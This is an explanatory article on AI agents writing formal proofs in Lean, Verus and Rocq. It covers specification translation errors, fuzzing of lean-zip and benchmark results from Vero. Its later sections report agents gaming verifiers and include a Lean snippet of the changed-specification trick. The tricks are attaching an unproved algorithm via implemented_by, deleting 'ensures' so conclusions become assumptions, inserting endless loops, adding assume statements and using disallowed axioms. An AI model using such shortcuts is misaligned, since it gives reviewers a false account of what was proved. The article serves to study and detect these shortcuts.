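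Sorting and searching depend on a comparison that obeys certain laws, such as that no item is less than itself. Another repository in Vero had a specification that a strictly ordered list contains no duplicates, but the Lean version covered every comparison function. An AI agent refuted it with a function that gives the same answer for every pair. If that answer is "less", the list 7, 7 counts as strictly ordered. The curators then added the missing laws as a condition.

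A translation can also lose assumptions that are stated far from the theorem that needs them. One theorem in CompCert's floating-point library assumes that a number format's precision is positive and smaller than its maximum exponent. In the Lean port, the agents declared these two assumptions once for a whole section of the file. Lean attaches such declarations only to theorems that refer to them, and this theorem did not, so it lost both. Other agents missed the error in eleven rounds of review. According to Wang and colleagues, agents noticed it when they tried to prove the theorem and found a counterexample, a format with precision 2 and maximum exponent 1.

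A proof attempt can expose an assumption that the translation dropped, because the theorem is often false without it. It is less likely to expose an added assumption or a weakened conclusion, since these make the theorem easier to prove.

A translation can keep the meaning and still lose something that later proofs need. The Rocq source of CompCert defines list membership by two rules, under which an item belongs to a list if it matches the first entry or belongs to the rest. The agents translated this as "some entry matches the item", which is equivalent. But other proofs depended on the two rules, and the new definition did not supply them. A later review caught the change, and the agents restored the original form.

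Sometimes the target language has no counterpart for a definition. CompCert uses an infinite sequence of events to represent a program that runs forever. Lean 4.33 cannot define such sequences the way Rocq does, so the agents used a function from positions to events. In Lean, two such functions are equal if they agree at every position, but in Rocq two infinite sequences with the same events are not automatically equal. The agents kept Rocq's separate definition of "same events" and proved that it is equivalent to equality in Lean.

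### What human review missed

Ye and colleagues reviewed Vero extensively, so it gives some idea of how many errors survive careful work. Thirteen of its repositories come from formal languages (Dafny, Verus and Rocq) and already had specifications to translate. The other 30 come from Python. For these, an AI agent drafted specifications in English from the documentation and tests, a human curator approved them, and an agent then wrote them in Lean. An agent carried out each stage, from choosing definitions to the final checks, and a curator had to approve the result before the next stage began. Each repository took a person between several hours and a few days.

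The benchmark has 2,705 specifications. After the review, the researchers let agents submit machine-checked proofs that a specification was faulty, and they compared every submission with the original source. They confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 repositories, about 1.4% of the total:

| Defect | Specifications | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated definition or meaning | 18 | 3 |
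| Missing condition | 17 | 6 |
| Disagreement with the reference program | 2 | 1 |
| Conflict between two specifications | 1 | 1 |

Sixteen of the 18 mistranslations were in one repository, a port of a Rocq development of Huffman coding, a data compression method. The paper warns that defects with a shared cause do not count as separate discoveries. It names five of the affected repositories, and all five came from Rocq or Verus, so a formal source evidently did not prevent these errors.

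Two specifications for a program handling Base64 contradicted each other. Base64 writes binary data as text, using 64 characters for the data and `=` as padding at the end. One specification required the program to accept `=` as padding. The other required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of `9` and `A`. The code of `=` is 61, between 57 for `9` and 65 for `A`, so no program could meet both. Each specification is plausible by itself, and a reviewer would have to look up the character codes to see the problem. An agent proved the contradiction in essentially one line, and the curators excluded `=` from the rejected range.

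The 1.4% rate is probably too low for translations in general. The researchers excluded repositories that they could not bring up to release quality, along with the defects found there. Their method detects only specifications that are false of the reference program or impossible to meet, because an agent can prove those faults. It misses specifications that are merely weak, since they give the agent nothing to refute. Adding a second auditor helped only a little. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and Codex found 30, but both found 25 of the same defects.

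### Testing 16,459 translations for emptiness

A different test can find some of the translations that require too little. Strelbytska and colleagues applied it to translations from TLA+, a language that engineers at Amazon and MongoDB use to describe how a system such as a database can move from one state to the next. The researchers collected 2,734 TLA+ files from 838 public repositories and extracted 16,459 pairs, each consisting of a system description and a property the system should have.

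A conventional program, TranSpec, and an AI agent each translated every pair into Verus. TranSpec applies fixed rules. TLA+ has no types and Verus requires them, so TranSpec has to infer a type for every variable, including variables that sometimes hold a number and sometimes a special "null" value. The agent, whose work another AI model reviewed, had more freedom to supply assumptions missing from the TLA+ text, some of which are in the configuration file of TLC, the usual checker for TLA+. For instance, if a description leaves the size of a cluster open and the configuration sets it to three, a property that fails for larger clusters can pass every check.

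If Verus accepts a translation while the proof of its theorem is still empty, the researchers classify the task as trivial or vacuous and discard it. The table follows both sets of translations to the end:

| | Fixed program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs attempted | 16,459 | 16,459 |
| Dropped first | 10,389 not translated | 2,851 judged unprovable |
| Remaining | 6,070 | 13,608 |
| Verified with an empty proof | 145 (2.4%) | 1,235 (9.1%) |
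| Dropped for other reasons | 765 rejected by Verus | 21 with a property of unknown type |
| Well-posed tasks | 5,160 | 12,352 |
| Proved | 3,094 | 492 of a sample of 500 |

The two percentages come from different sets of pairs, so they do not show that the agent was four times as likely to produce an empty theorem. TranSpec failed to translate 63% of the pairs, so its 6,070 translations cover only descriptions that its rules could handle, while the agent's 13,608 include many others. The agent had removed the properties it judged unprovable, which raises the share of trivial ones among the rest. TranSpec's total also includes 765 files that Verus rejected, which therefore could not pass with an empty proof. Leaving them out raises its rate to 2.7%. A fair comparison would use only the pairs that both methods translated.

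The proof counts are not comparable either. The sample of 500 contains only pairs whose TranSpec version had already been proved, so a 98% success rate on it can't be used to estimate the rate for the agent's other translations.

An empty proof can also succeed because the property is meaningful but simple, since Verus passes each claim to an SMT solver, which can prove such properties without help. The 1,235 discarded tasks therefore probably include some good translations of easy properties.

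Other vacuous theorems pass the test because they need a real proof. One pair in the collection describes a protocol similar to Raft, which computers in a cluster use to choose a leader. The property, Agreement, is that no two computers are leaders in the same term of office. An AI agent was supposed to prove Agreement, but at first it claimed that the property was false and gave a sequence of ten steps ending with two leaders. A second agent, acting as reviewer, found that the first step was impossible. To start an election, a computer must send a message to each of the others, but the description required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once, so no computer in a cluster of two or more could become a candidate. The first agent then proved Agreement by showing this, so the theorem was true only because the protocol never elects a leader.

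The fault was in the original TLA+ description, and the translation had faithfully preserved it.

### Comparing two translations of one text

Translating the same source twice and comparing the results can also reveal errors. Strelbytska and colleagues did this when they selected 40 pairs for a benchmark. They required both translations to state the same theorem and add no assumptions to those in the TLA+ source. In one case, the two translations contained opposite claims about a system description with a deliberate bug. An emptiness test would not reveal the contradiction, since each claim could need a substantial proof.

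Even careful readers can interpret the same English text differently. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how often two AI models formalise the same text in the same way. The texts were numerical eligibility criteria, such as a minimum age, from 96 clinical trials. One model turned each text into a formal condition in Dafny. The other read the original text separately and wrote a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. It was given the names and types of the first model's variables but not the limits. Dafny then tried to prove that the program and the condition always give the same answer. If one model reads "over 18" as more than 18 and the other as at least 18, the proof fails.

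| Specifier | Implementer | Texts compared | Agreement | Contradiction | Missing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 83 | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 91 | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 96 | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

When the same model did both jobs, the results disagreed on about 41% of the texts, compared with 47% to 86% for the other pairings. Repeated runs changed the average rates by less than two percentage points. Same-model agreement fell from 79% for texts with one to three conditions to 15% for those with eight or more, although only 13 texts had that many conditions.

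Part of this disagreement comes from the study's design. Maji told the specifier to read literally and the implementer to infer what the trial's authors intended, so their instructions differed even when both were the same model. Several of the models are also small, and larger ones might agree more often. The study is better evidence that a single formalisation can hide an open question of interpretation than of how often this happens.

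Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 programs at the first attempt, because any mistake in the list was in both the program and the condition. In the main experiment, one implementer called the specifier's condition instead of writing its own, and Dafny also accepted this. Without this case, the agreement rate in the third row falls to 13.2%.

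Even real agreement does not show that either reading is right, because the study had no correct answers to compare them with. In one case, the models agreed on criteria that no patient could meet. The comparison also cannot detect criteria that the specifier overlooked, because the implementer's program takes only the specifier's variables as inputs and cannot test anything else.

### Proving that a translation matches its source

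If both languages are formal, a proof of equivalence can replace these comparisons. The port of CompCert has no such proof, only reviews by agents and tests against the original compiler. The two compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 test programs after each of the nine stages compared. A further 202 functions gave identical results on 37.4 million inputs. These tests run the compiler, so they cannot check the theorem statements or the definitions of what C and assembly programs mean. The port relies on the reviews for those. Reviews and repairs together accounted for about 59% of the recorded AI usage, more than twice as much as the main effort to reconstruct the proofs.

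Theorem's *lf-lean*, which the software verification company of that name published in February 2026, does include proofs of equivalence. It is a Lean translation of all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook written in Rocq. For each statement, the process works as follows:

1. A program derives from the Rocq source a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean translation.
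3. Two existing tools export the Lean version and import it into Rocq.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the source and the imported version correspond.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the required theorem and that it uses no unapproved assumptions.

Two ordinary data types are usually said to "correspond" if they are isomorphic, meaning that there are functions from each type to the other, and converting a value to the other type and back returns the original value. This definition fails for statements because Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, which makes any two true statements isomorphic. If a compiler is correct, `True` would count as a correct translation of "this compiler is correct". The CompCert theorems that agents had reduced to `True` could therefore have passed.

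Theorem solves this by requiring the parts of a statement to correspond as well. A type of the form *F*(*A*, *B*) must translate to one of the form *F*′(*A*′, *B*′), where *A* corresponds to *A*′ and *B* to *B*′. *F*(*C*, *D*) must also correspond to *F*′(*C*′, *D*′) for all other corresponding types *C*, *C*′ and *D*, *D*′. Similarly, the equality sign in a statement such as 1 = 1 must have a counterpart that is true for the same pairs of numbers as the original. A counterpart that was always true would not qualify, because it would be true for 1 and 2, which are not equal.

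The grader also has to prevent translations from introducing contradictions, a problem related to vacuous specifications. If the Rocq source leaves the real numbers undefined and lists only their properties, a translator could define them as an empty type while still assuming those properties. Any equivalence could then be proved from the contradiction.

AI models completed 1,237 of the 1,276 translations without help. Six difficult statements blocked another 33, which the models finished after people solved the six in about 15 hours. About 6,000 lines of Rocq statements became 25,000 lines of Lean, with 215,000 lines of proof that the two correspond. Gross (2026), in *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, calls the Lean version "non-idiomatic". Theorem suspects that the models wrote their own copies of library definitions because this was easier, and used awkward constructions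 to match the Rocq source. Such a specification would be harder for people to read, but they can read the Rocq original instead if they trust Rocq, the two conversion tools and one additional axiom about how Rocq treats proofs.

Mechanical translators can avoid a separate proof for each statement. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) presents a method that translates both definitions and proofs from HOL Light, another proof assistant, so Rocq checks every theorem again. The method replaces HOL Light's types with Rocq's own, so a theorem about HOL Light's natural numbers becomes one about Rocq's. The translated proofs of one large library occupy 91 gigabytes and take Rocq 21 hours to check.

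A researcher can also prove a property of the translator itself. *Lava* (2026) translates programs into Rocq from Liquid Haskell, which adds logical conditions to Haskell's types. Its central result is that a proof of a false statement in Liquid Haskell would become a proof of a false statement in Rocq. Since Rocq's logic is consistent, Rocq would expose the error. The guarantee does not cover completeness, so a program that Liquid Haskell accepts may still produce Rocq code that does not type-check or has conditions that Rocq's automation cannot prove.

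None of these methods works for a specification translated from English, because the English text has no formal meaning to compare the translation with. For a Python program, someone would first have to define in the proof assistant what Python code means. A translation proved equivalent to its source also keeps any mistakes in the source. If Strelbytska and colleagues had proved their translation of the Raft-like protocol equivalent to the TLA+ original, the protocol would still never elect a leader.

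## Does the proof cover the code that runs?

A theorem applies only to the definitions it mentions. A working program usually also contains code that nobody has written theorems about, and it depends on a compiler and a runtime, the support code that manages memory and files while the program runs. Calling the program "verified" can therefore overstate what has been proved, even if every proof is complete and every specification means what its author intended.

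### How AI agents built lean-zip

Claude's Lean version of zlib is part of a package called lean-zip. Kim Morrison ran the experiment at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. De Moura describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, its core compression method. This version then passed the C library's existing test suite. Next, Claude stated and proved the main properties as theorems. The fourth step, still in progress in February 2026, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one. Until that proof exists, the theorems apply only to the readable version.

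The little human guidance that Claude received included a very complicated prompt from Morrison, as de Moura told The Peterman Post in an interview.

The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original bytes. The size limit comes from "fuel", a counter that goes down with each step of a recursive function so that Lean can check that the function finishes. Limiting the data size let Claude prove that the fuel was sufficient. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June contain a newer version of the theorem, which has no fixed limit and covers all data up to a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

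In *Lean*, the slides for a talk in March, de Moura (2026) announced the result with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." In his slides for a talk in May, he dropped these words and described the result as round-trip correctness at every compression level, which is much closer to the theorem.

### What 105 million test runs found

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reports an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The blog's author had a Claude agent do the work. To keep the agent from stopping early on the assumption that the code had no bugs, the author first removed all theorems and documentation. The author also removed an optional connection to the original C library. Anyone who uses lean-zip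 through that connection runs the C code, which none of the theorems cover.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They targeted six parts of the library: ZIP extraction, gzip decompression, raw DEFLATE decompression, two kinds of tar archive, and compression. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. The fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs and found four inputs that caused crashes. They found no memory faults in the code written in Lean, but they exposed two faults elsewhere in the program.

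The first was a denial of service, a way for an attacker to make the program stop working. The header of a ZIP archive gives the compressed size of each file in it. lean-zip's archive parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the actual size of the archive. The header of a 156-byte archive could give a size of several exabytes, which made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first. None of lean-zip's theorems covered its archive parser, so this fault does not contradict them.

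The second fault was in Lean's runtime. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* bytes of memory plus 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine, this sum starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, and the function that reads the file can then write past the end of that memory. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. A 156-byte archive was enough to trigger it, again through an unchecked size in the header. Checking the header would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs that read files would still have been exposed to the overflow.

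A theorem about the parser might not have revealed the overflow either. In Lean's logic, an array of bytes can have any length, and a program never runs out of memory. The overflow exists only in the C++ code that implements these arrays.

Someone who installs lean-zip to open archives from strangers runs a program that includes the parser and the runtime, and a 156-byte file can crash that program. For this user, the result undercuts any claim of end-to-end verification, even though the fault is outside the proofs.

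The post's author nevertheless finds the lack of memory errors in lean-zip's own code more remarkable, and compares it with an earlier study of CompCert. In that study, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. On this reading, lean-zip's proofs were reliable for the code they covered.

The fuzzing is only weak evidence for the round-trip theorem. The theorem is about data that lean-zip has compressed, while fuzzers mostly feed a decompressor damaged or malicious files. The fuzzing also targeted crashes and memory errors, which most Lean programs avoid whether or not anyone has proved theorems about them. Lean normally requires either a proof that an array position exists or a check at run time. Claude, which had no information that the code was verified, credited Lean's type system and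 its rules for recursion. The test is therefore better evidence about Lean as a programming language than about the theorems.

The post also shows how easily unverified code can be described as verified. It first calls the stripped package, including its archive handling, "purely the verified code", and only later explains that the archive parser never had any theorems. Listing the functions the theorems cover would avoid this confusion.

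### What a round-trip theorem leaves open

A round-trip theorem is a weak specification, even for the functions it mentions. This pair of functions meets it without compressing anything:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (_level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
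```

The type `Except String ByteArray` means the function returns either an error message or some bytes, and `.ok` marks a success. The "compressor" returns its input, so decompression has nothing to undo. A pair of functions in which the first adds one to every byte and the second subtracts it would also meet the specification, although no other program could read the resulting files. The theorem does exclude any pair that loses data, which is the fault users of a compression library have most reason to fear.

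Other theorems could exclude these pairs. De Moura mentions separate round-trip proofs for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, but functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy those too. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! also lists Huffman coding, which gives frequent symbols shorter codes, and CRC32, a checksum for detecting damaged data, among the parts with proofs. Neither account describes a theorem that the compressed data follows the published DEFLATE standard or is smaller than the input. De Moura cites the test suite as evidence that lean-zip agrees with the C library. lean-zip is clearly a real compressor, but the published evidence for this comes from tests.

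A theorem about a compression format, independent of any one compressor, requires a formal version of the format's standard. Senjak (2018) wrote one for DEFLATE in Coq, as Rocq was then called, and proved that a compressor was the inverse of the decompressor. But the official standard is an English document, so Senjak could only test whether the formal version matched it.

A theorem can also be about the size of the output. A separate Lean package, Reservoir's *huffman* (2026), includes a proof that its Huffman coding is optimal, meaning that no other code of the same kind gives a shorter result for the same symbol frequencies. No one could prove this of a compressor that returned its input unchanged.

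ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example of a more informative theorem about a decompressor. The blog's author wrote a decoder in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Part of the decoder builds a table of states from a list of symbol probabilities. Each state stands for one symbol and determines how many bits to read next and which states can follow. AI models proved that whenever the function returns a table, the table has four properties:

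- it has the right number of states;
- each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for;
- whatever bits the decoder reads, the next state is one that exists;
- for each symbol that can occur and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

The models took about 20 minutes and had to change the table-building code to make the proof manageable. A fast decoder relies on all four properties, and without a proof, programmers would at best record them in comments.

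Even so, a function that never returned a table would meet this specification. A function that put the states in a different order from the Zstandard standard might also meet it, although a decoder using that function would misread other programs' files. The standard includes three sample tables, which the author used as ordinary tests, and these would catch both faults.

### When other code replaces the definition

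Lean also lets an author prove a theorem about one function and run another in its place. The attribute `implemented_by`, which came up earlier as a danger for `native_decide`, has this effect on ordinary programs too. Suppose that `withdrawFaulty`, the function that lets customers keep their full balance when they withdraw more than 100, comes earlier in the file:

```lean
@[implemented_by withdrawFaulty]
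def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  balance - amount

theorem withdraw_200_150 : withdraw 200 150 = 50 := by decide

#eval withdraw 200 150   -- prints 200
```

The kernel uses the definition of `withdraw`, so the theorem is true and its axiom report is empty. General theorems such as `withdraw_restores` are also still proved. But the compiler replaces every call to `withdraw` with a call to `withdrawFaulty`, so the finished program gives money away. The theorems here are about a function that never runs, but none of them is false, unlike in the cases where `native_decide` turned a difference between the two versions into a false theorem.

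An evaluation check runs the compiled code, so it can reveal the fault, but only if its inputs include a case where the two functions differ. The three `#guard` lines from earlier would pass despite the fault.

Authors usually use `implemented_by` so that they can prove theorems about a simple definition and run a faster one. If they can prove that the two are equal, `csimp` is a better choice.

`extern` substitutes code from outside Lean. Lean's own library depends on such code. For example, its function for reading files calls the C function through which lean-zip reached the buffer overflow. Lean has no definition of what C code means, so proving that a C function matches its Lean counterpart would first require a formal model of C.

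Such a model exists for machine code. ImperialViolet's author used LNSym, Amazon's Lean model of ARM processors, to prove that pieces of assembly code were equivalent to Lean functions, and then called the assembly code through `extern`. If this worked at scale, AI systems could optimise assembly code freely without introducing functional errors. The method worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several AI models could get it to work for larger ones. One small example from LNSym's repository needed more memory than the author's computer had.

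### Correct output on 20,440 graphs

Ye and colleagues came across a deliberate use of this gap while developing Vero. One of its repositories, a translation of a Python library, asks for a function that finds the length of the shortest path between two points in a graph. The specification requires the result to be the smallest length of any path between them. To meet it honestly, an agent has to write a search algorithm and prove that it never misses a shorter path.

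According to Ye and colleagues, one submission avoided this proof. In Lean's logic, it defined the function as whatever number meets the specification, so the proof that the function meets the specification was immediate. Lean cannot run such a definition, so the submission used `implemented_by` to attach a real shortest-path algorithm for the compiled program. It proved nothing about that algorithm.

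The researchers compared the submission with the reference program on 20,440 generated graphs and found no difference in the output. The attached algorithm appeared to be correct, but the submission had no proof that it was. Comparing outputs cannot detect a missing proof, so testing more graphs would not have helped if the algorithm was correct. The axiom report could not reveal the problem either, because `implemented_by` adds no axiom.

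A stronger specification would not have prevented this. The logical definition amounts to "whatever answer satisfies the specification", so it changes along with the specification. Ye and colleagues point out that the trick works for any task whose specification has one best answer, so they changed the grader to reject any submission that uses `implemented_by` in the files meant for the program.

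### Why a percentage of proved properties misleads

Even without such tricks, a report that an AI system has proved most of a program's properties can give the wrong impression. In Vero's main mode, an agent has 90 minutes to write the functions of a repository and prove that they meet every specification. Four configurations got these results:

| Agent | Specifications proved, of 2,705 | Share | Repositories completed, of 43 |
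|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 2,362 | 87.3% | 27 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 1,759 | 65.0% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,610 | 59.5% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,270 | 47.0% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 at its highest effort proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 63% of the repositories. The two measures also rank the agents differently. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 proved more specifications than Claude Opus 4.8 but completed a quarter as many repositories.

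Ye and colleagues count completed repositories for two reasons. Specifications differ greatly in difficulty, so an agent can reach a high percentage by proving only the easy ones. And when the agent wrote the program itself, a missing proof may mean the program is wrong.

The failures were also very unevenly spread. A repository has about 63 specifications on average. If each one had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would complete a repository of that size about once in 5,000 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 27 because its 343 failures were all in the other 16 repositories, about 21 in each. According to the researchers, a repository's remaining specifications typically depend on the same few missing facts about the program.

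Those specifications can be the ones that matter most. The code in one repository checks the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 112 of the repository's 119 specifications, or 94%. Four of the seven it failed to prove are about wildcard names, which let one certificate cover many addresses under the same domain. A mistake there could let a certificate for one site pass as valid for another. All the agents failed on the same seven, whether they wrote the program themselves or only had to prove a supplied program correct.

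Another repository contains a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain, modelled on a piggy bank. Every agent proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications. These concern single calls to the contract. For instance, one is that only the owner can smash the piggy bank. The remaining six concern what can happen over a series of calls. One is that the balance recorded in the contract equals the money in its account, provided no payments are waiting to go out. An owner told that the contract was "74% verified" would probably assume that the proofs covered the balance.

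Models newer than those Ye and colleagues tested may complete more repositories. A longer time limit might also help, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were often still writing proofs when their time ran out. But neither change would let readers learn more from a percentage about the specifications still missing.

Even a complete set of proofs covers only what is in the specifications. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but hard to reason about. GPT-5.5 at both effort levels and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19 specifications. When they had to use the reference program, they proved only 12. The replacement is correct, and its proofs are about the code that runs. But the specifications do not limit the running time, and for 20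 workers and 20 jobs the program would have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments.

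## How often do AI agents hand in proofs that rest on a shortcut?

A shortcut here is anything that gets a claim accepted without the required proof: a stub, an added assumption, a disallowed axiom or a changed specification. The submission that used `implemented_by` to attach an unproved algorithm took a shortcut, because it did not prove everything the task required. Replacing the Hungarian algorithm with a slow search doesn't count as one, since the agents that did this still completed all the required proofs.

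The most useful figures come from Vero, where disallowed axioms account for about 1.7% of results and missing proofs are far more common. Other researchers describe similar shortcuts but mostly do not count them.

### Disallowed axioms in Vero

Ye and colleagues tested each of their four agent configurations twice, once writing the program itself and once with a supplied program. The grader accepts only Lean's three standard axioms, and it rejected 368 results because a proof depended on some other axiom. With 2,705 specifications and eight combinations of agent and mode, there were 21,640 results. If the 368 cover all eight combinations, they are:

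- 1.7% of all results;
- 4.9% of the 7,483 results that did not pass;
- 2.5% of the 14,525 finished proofs, meaning those that the grader either accepted or rejected for an axiom.

The last figure is the most relevant to a reviewer who has just received a finished proof. But it is an average over very different repositories, and four of the 43 account for 63% of the rejections:

| Repository | Results | Rejected for an axiom | Share |
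|---|---|---|---|
| Base58, a text encoding with 58 characters | 424 | 67 | 15.8% |
| Reed–Solomon error correction | 384 | 53 | 13.8% |
| Sorted lists, sets and dictionaries | 392 | 52 | 13.3% |
| Bitmasks | 992 | 60 | 6.0% |
| The other 39 repositories | 19,448 | 136 | 0.7% |

Ye and colleagues attribute this concentration to large finite domains, where an agent can settle a claim by having compiled code try every case. They call `native_decide` the dominant pattern but do not break the 368 down by axiom. Their appendix names the axiom as `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the older form, although Vero ran on Lean 4.29.1. The grader's list of permitted axioms excludes both the old and new forms, so this does not affect the count.

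In the Base58 repository, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort had to prove that converting any of the 58 digits to its character and back returns the same digit, and it did so with `native_decide`. The claim is true, and Ye and colleagues describe the tactic as "legitimate Lean". But the agent failed 28 of the repository's 53 specifications because its proofs relied on disallowed axioms. Theorems inherit axioms from the lemmas they use, so the 28 rejections may come from only a few uses of the tactic.

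A claim can be true even if its proof uses a disallowed axiom. For three of Vero's 38 confirmed specification defects, the agent's proof had failed the axiom check, and the researchers confirmed the defect by reconstructing the proof. They confirmed a fourth by independently repeating the native evaluation.

### Missing proofs

Most unfinished specifications in Vero had no proof for the grader to reject. Ye and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 left about 78% of their unfinished specifications without a proof. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, a third of the unfinished specifications failed to build, and the grader rejected another 14% as cheating.

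The 78% seems to be an average over the two Claude models. According to the appendix, Opus 4.8 left 1,830 specifications unfinished across both modes. Of these, 1,809 (about 99%) had no proof and 21 had a disallowed axiom. If so, Sonnet 5's share without a proof must have been well below 78%.

The 14% figure overstates how much more prone GPT-5.5 was to shortcuts than Opus 4.8. When GPT-5.5 both wrote and proved the program, it left 343 specifications unfinished, and 14% of those is about 48. Opus 4.8 left 1,095 unfinished in the same mode, and 21 of them, or 1.9%, had a disallowed axiom. Measured against finished proofs, the rates are about 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for Opus 4.8. This calculation assumes that the 14% applies to that mode alone, which is unclear from the paper. Still, it shows how a stronger agent can have a higher share of shortcuts among its failures simply because it has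 fewer failures of other kinds.

### Changed specifications and added assumptions

Vero cannot measure how often agents change a specification. Its grader copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the repository, which restores the original specifications, so any change to them disappears before grading.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models generate Rust programs, verified with Verus, to train other models. The pipeline filters out proofs that Verus accepts without fully verifying the program, which smaller models were particularly prone to write. Changing the specification was the most common pattern and adding assumptions was also common, but the paper does not give frequencies for either. The models generated 43.2 million programs and the final dataset has 6.9 million, but most of the difference comes from duplicates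 and failed proofs.

In its example of a changed specification, a model had to prove that a set containing exactly the natural numbers below some bound is finite and has the expected size. The model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which separates what a Verus proof may assume from what it must establish. Both conclusions thereby became assumptions, and nothing remained to prove. The same trick in Lean would look like this:

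```lean
-- the task
theorem withdraw_le (balance amount : Nat) :
    withdraw balance amount ≤ balance := by
  sorry

-- the submission
theorem withdraw_le (balance amount : Nat)
    (h : withdraw balance amount ≤ balance) : True :=
  trivial
```

The submitted theorem has the right name, no stub and an empty axiom report. Only a comparison with the original statement reveals the change.

In the paper's example of an added assumption, a function checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The code is correct, but to verify it, Verus needs a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop. The model used `assume` to state the conclusion after the loop instead of supplying an invariant.

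A third example did break the program. A model inserted an endless loop just before the point where a function returns its result, so the function would never have returned anything. Verus accepted it because code after an endless loop never runs, so any claim about the result holds. Verus has since closed this gap by requiring evidence that loops finish.

### Accident, permission or intent

The counts above combine results with different causes. Many of the missing proofs in Vero were probably due to the 90-minute time limit, which cut off 223 of the 344 runs. Each obligation starts as a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, so if an agent never reaches it, the benchmark's original `sorry` remains. When Opus 4.8 had to write the program as well as the proofs, it had a median of 195 lines of proof after 30 minutes and reached 811 only in the last half hour.

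Stubs in a program can also inflate the number of missing proofs. In the Huffman coding repository, Opus 4.8 left three functions unwritten, so the module failed to build and the agent scored zero on all 127 specifications. When given a program, it proved 116 of them. None of this suggests that an agent tried to deceive anyone, but the grader's counts don't show whether an agent admitted that work was missing or claimed to have finished.

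Other shortcuts may not break any instruction. Ye and colleagues do not reproduce the instructions they gave the agents, so readers cannot tell whether the agents were told not to use `native_decide`. An agent that had not been told which axioms were permitted could reasonably treat it as an ordinary tactic, since Lean accepts it without a warning. The word "cheating" in the paper's main text is therefore too strong for many of these rejections.

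Sometimes an agent's instructions require it to make assumptions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) presents a skill for verifying doubly linked lists in Verus. A skill is a folder of instructions and reference material that an AI agent loads for a particular task. Under this one, the agent may not weaken a specification to help the verifier. But if a list relies on pointers or library code that Verus cannot handle well, the agent must mark the affected functions as trusted and document the assumption.

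Only the shortcut itself or a record of the agent's reasoning can provide evidence that the agent deliberately tried to pass the grader. Deleting `ensures` is more suspicious than using `native_decide`, because the model had a fixed statement to prove and no honest proof requires changing it. The endless loop also has no plausible use in the program. In Vero, the clearest case is the shortest-path submission that used `implemented_by`. That construction takes some planning and makes the result look complete in every test. Ye and colleagues don't count such submissions.

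Even these cases do not establish what the model was trying to do. A model trained on proofs that Verus accepted may repeat a pattern because it worked before, without representing the difference between satisfying the verifier and proving the claim. The reason for a shortcut matters to a reviewer mainly in choosing a remedy. More time helps if the work is unfinished, and clearer instructions help if the agent did not know a tactic was forbidden. If the agent ignores a clear prohibition, the reviewer needs checks that the agent cannot influence.

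### Does telling agents not to cheat work?

In the Dafny and Verus prompts for their vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues forbid the model to use `assume` or other ways around verification, and repeat this in capital letters near the end. A script also searches each answer for known bypasses. If it finds one, the model gets an error message and another attempt, up to five attempts in total for most tasks. A model could therefore try a bypass first and then produce a genuine proof, and the final score would record only the success. The researchers do not report how often the script found a bypass, so the effect of the prohibition is unknown.

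They also read five successful outputs for each language and data source, roughly 120 in all, and found no cheating that the script had missed. This is reassuring, but if 1% of the successful outputs contained an undetected shortcut, a random sample of 120 would still include none of them about 30% of the time.

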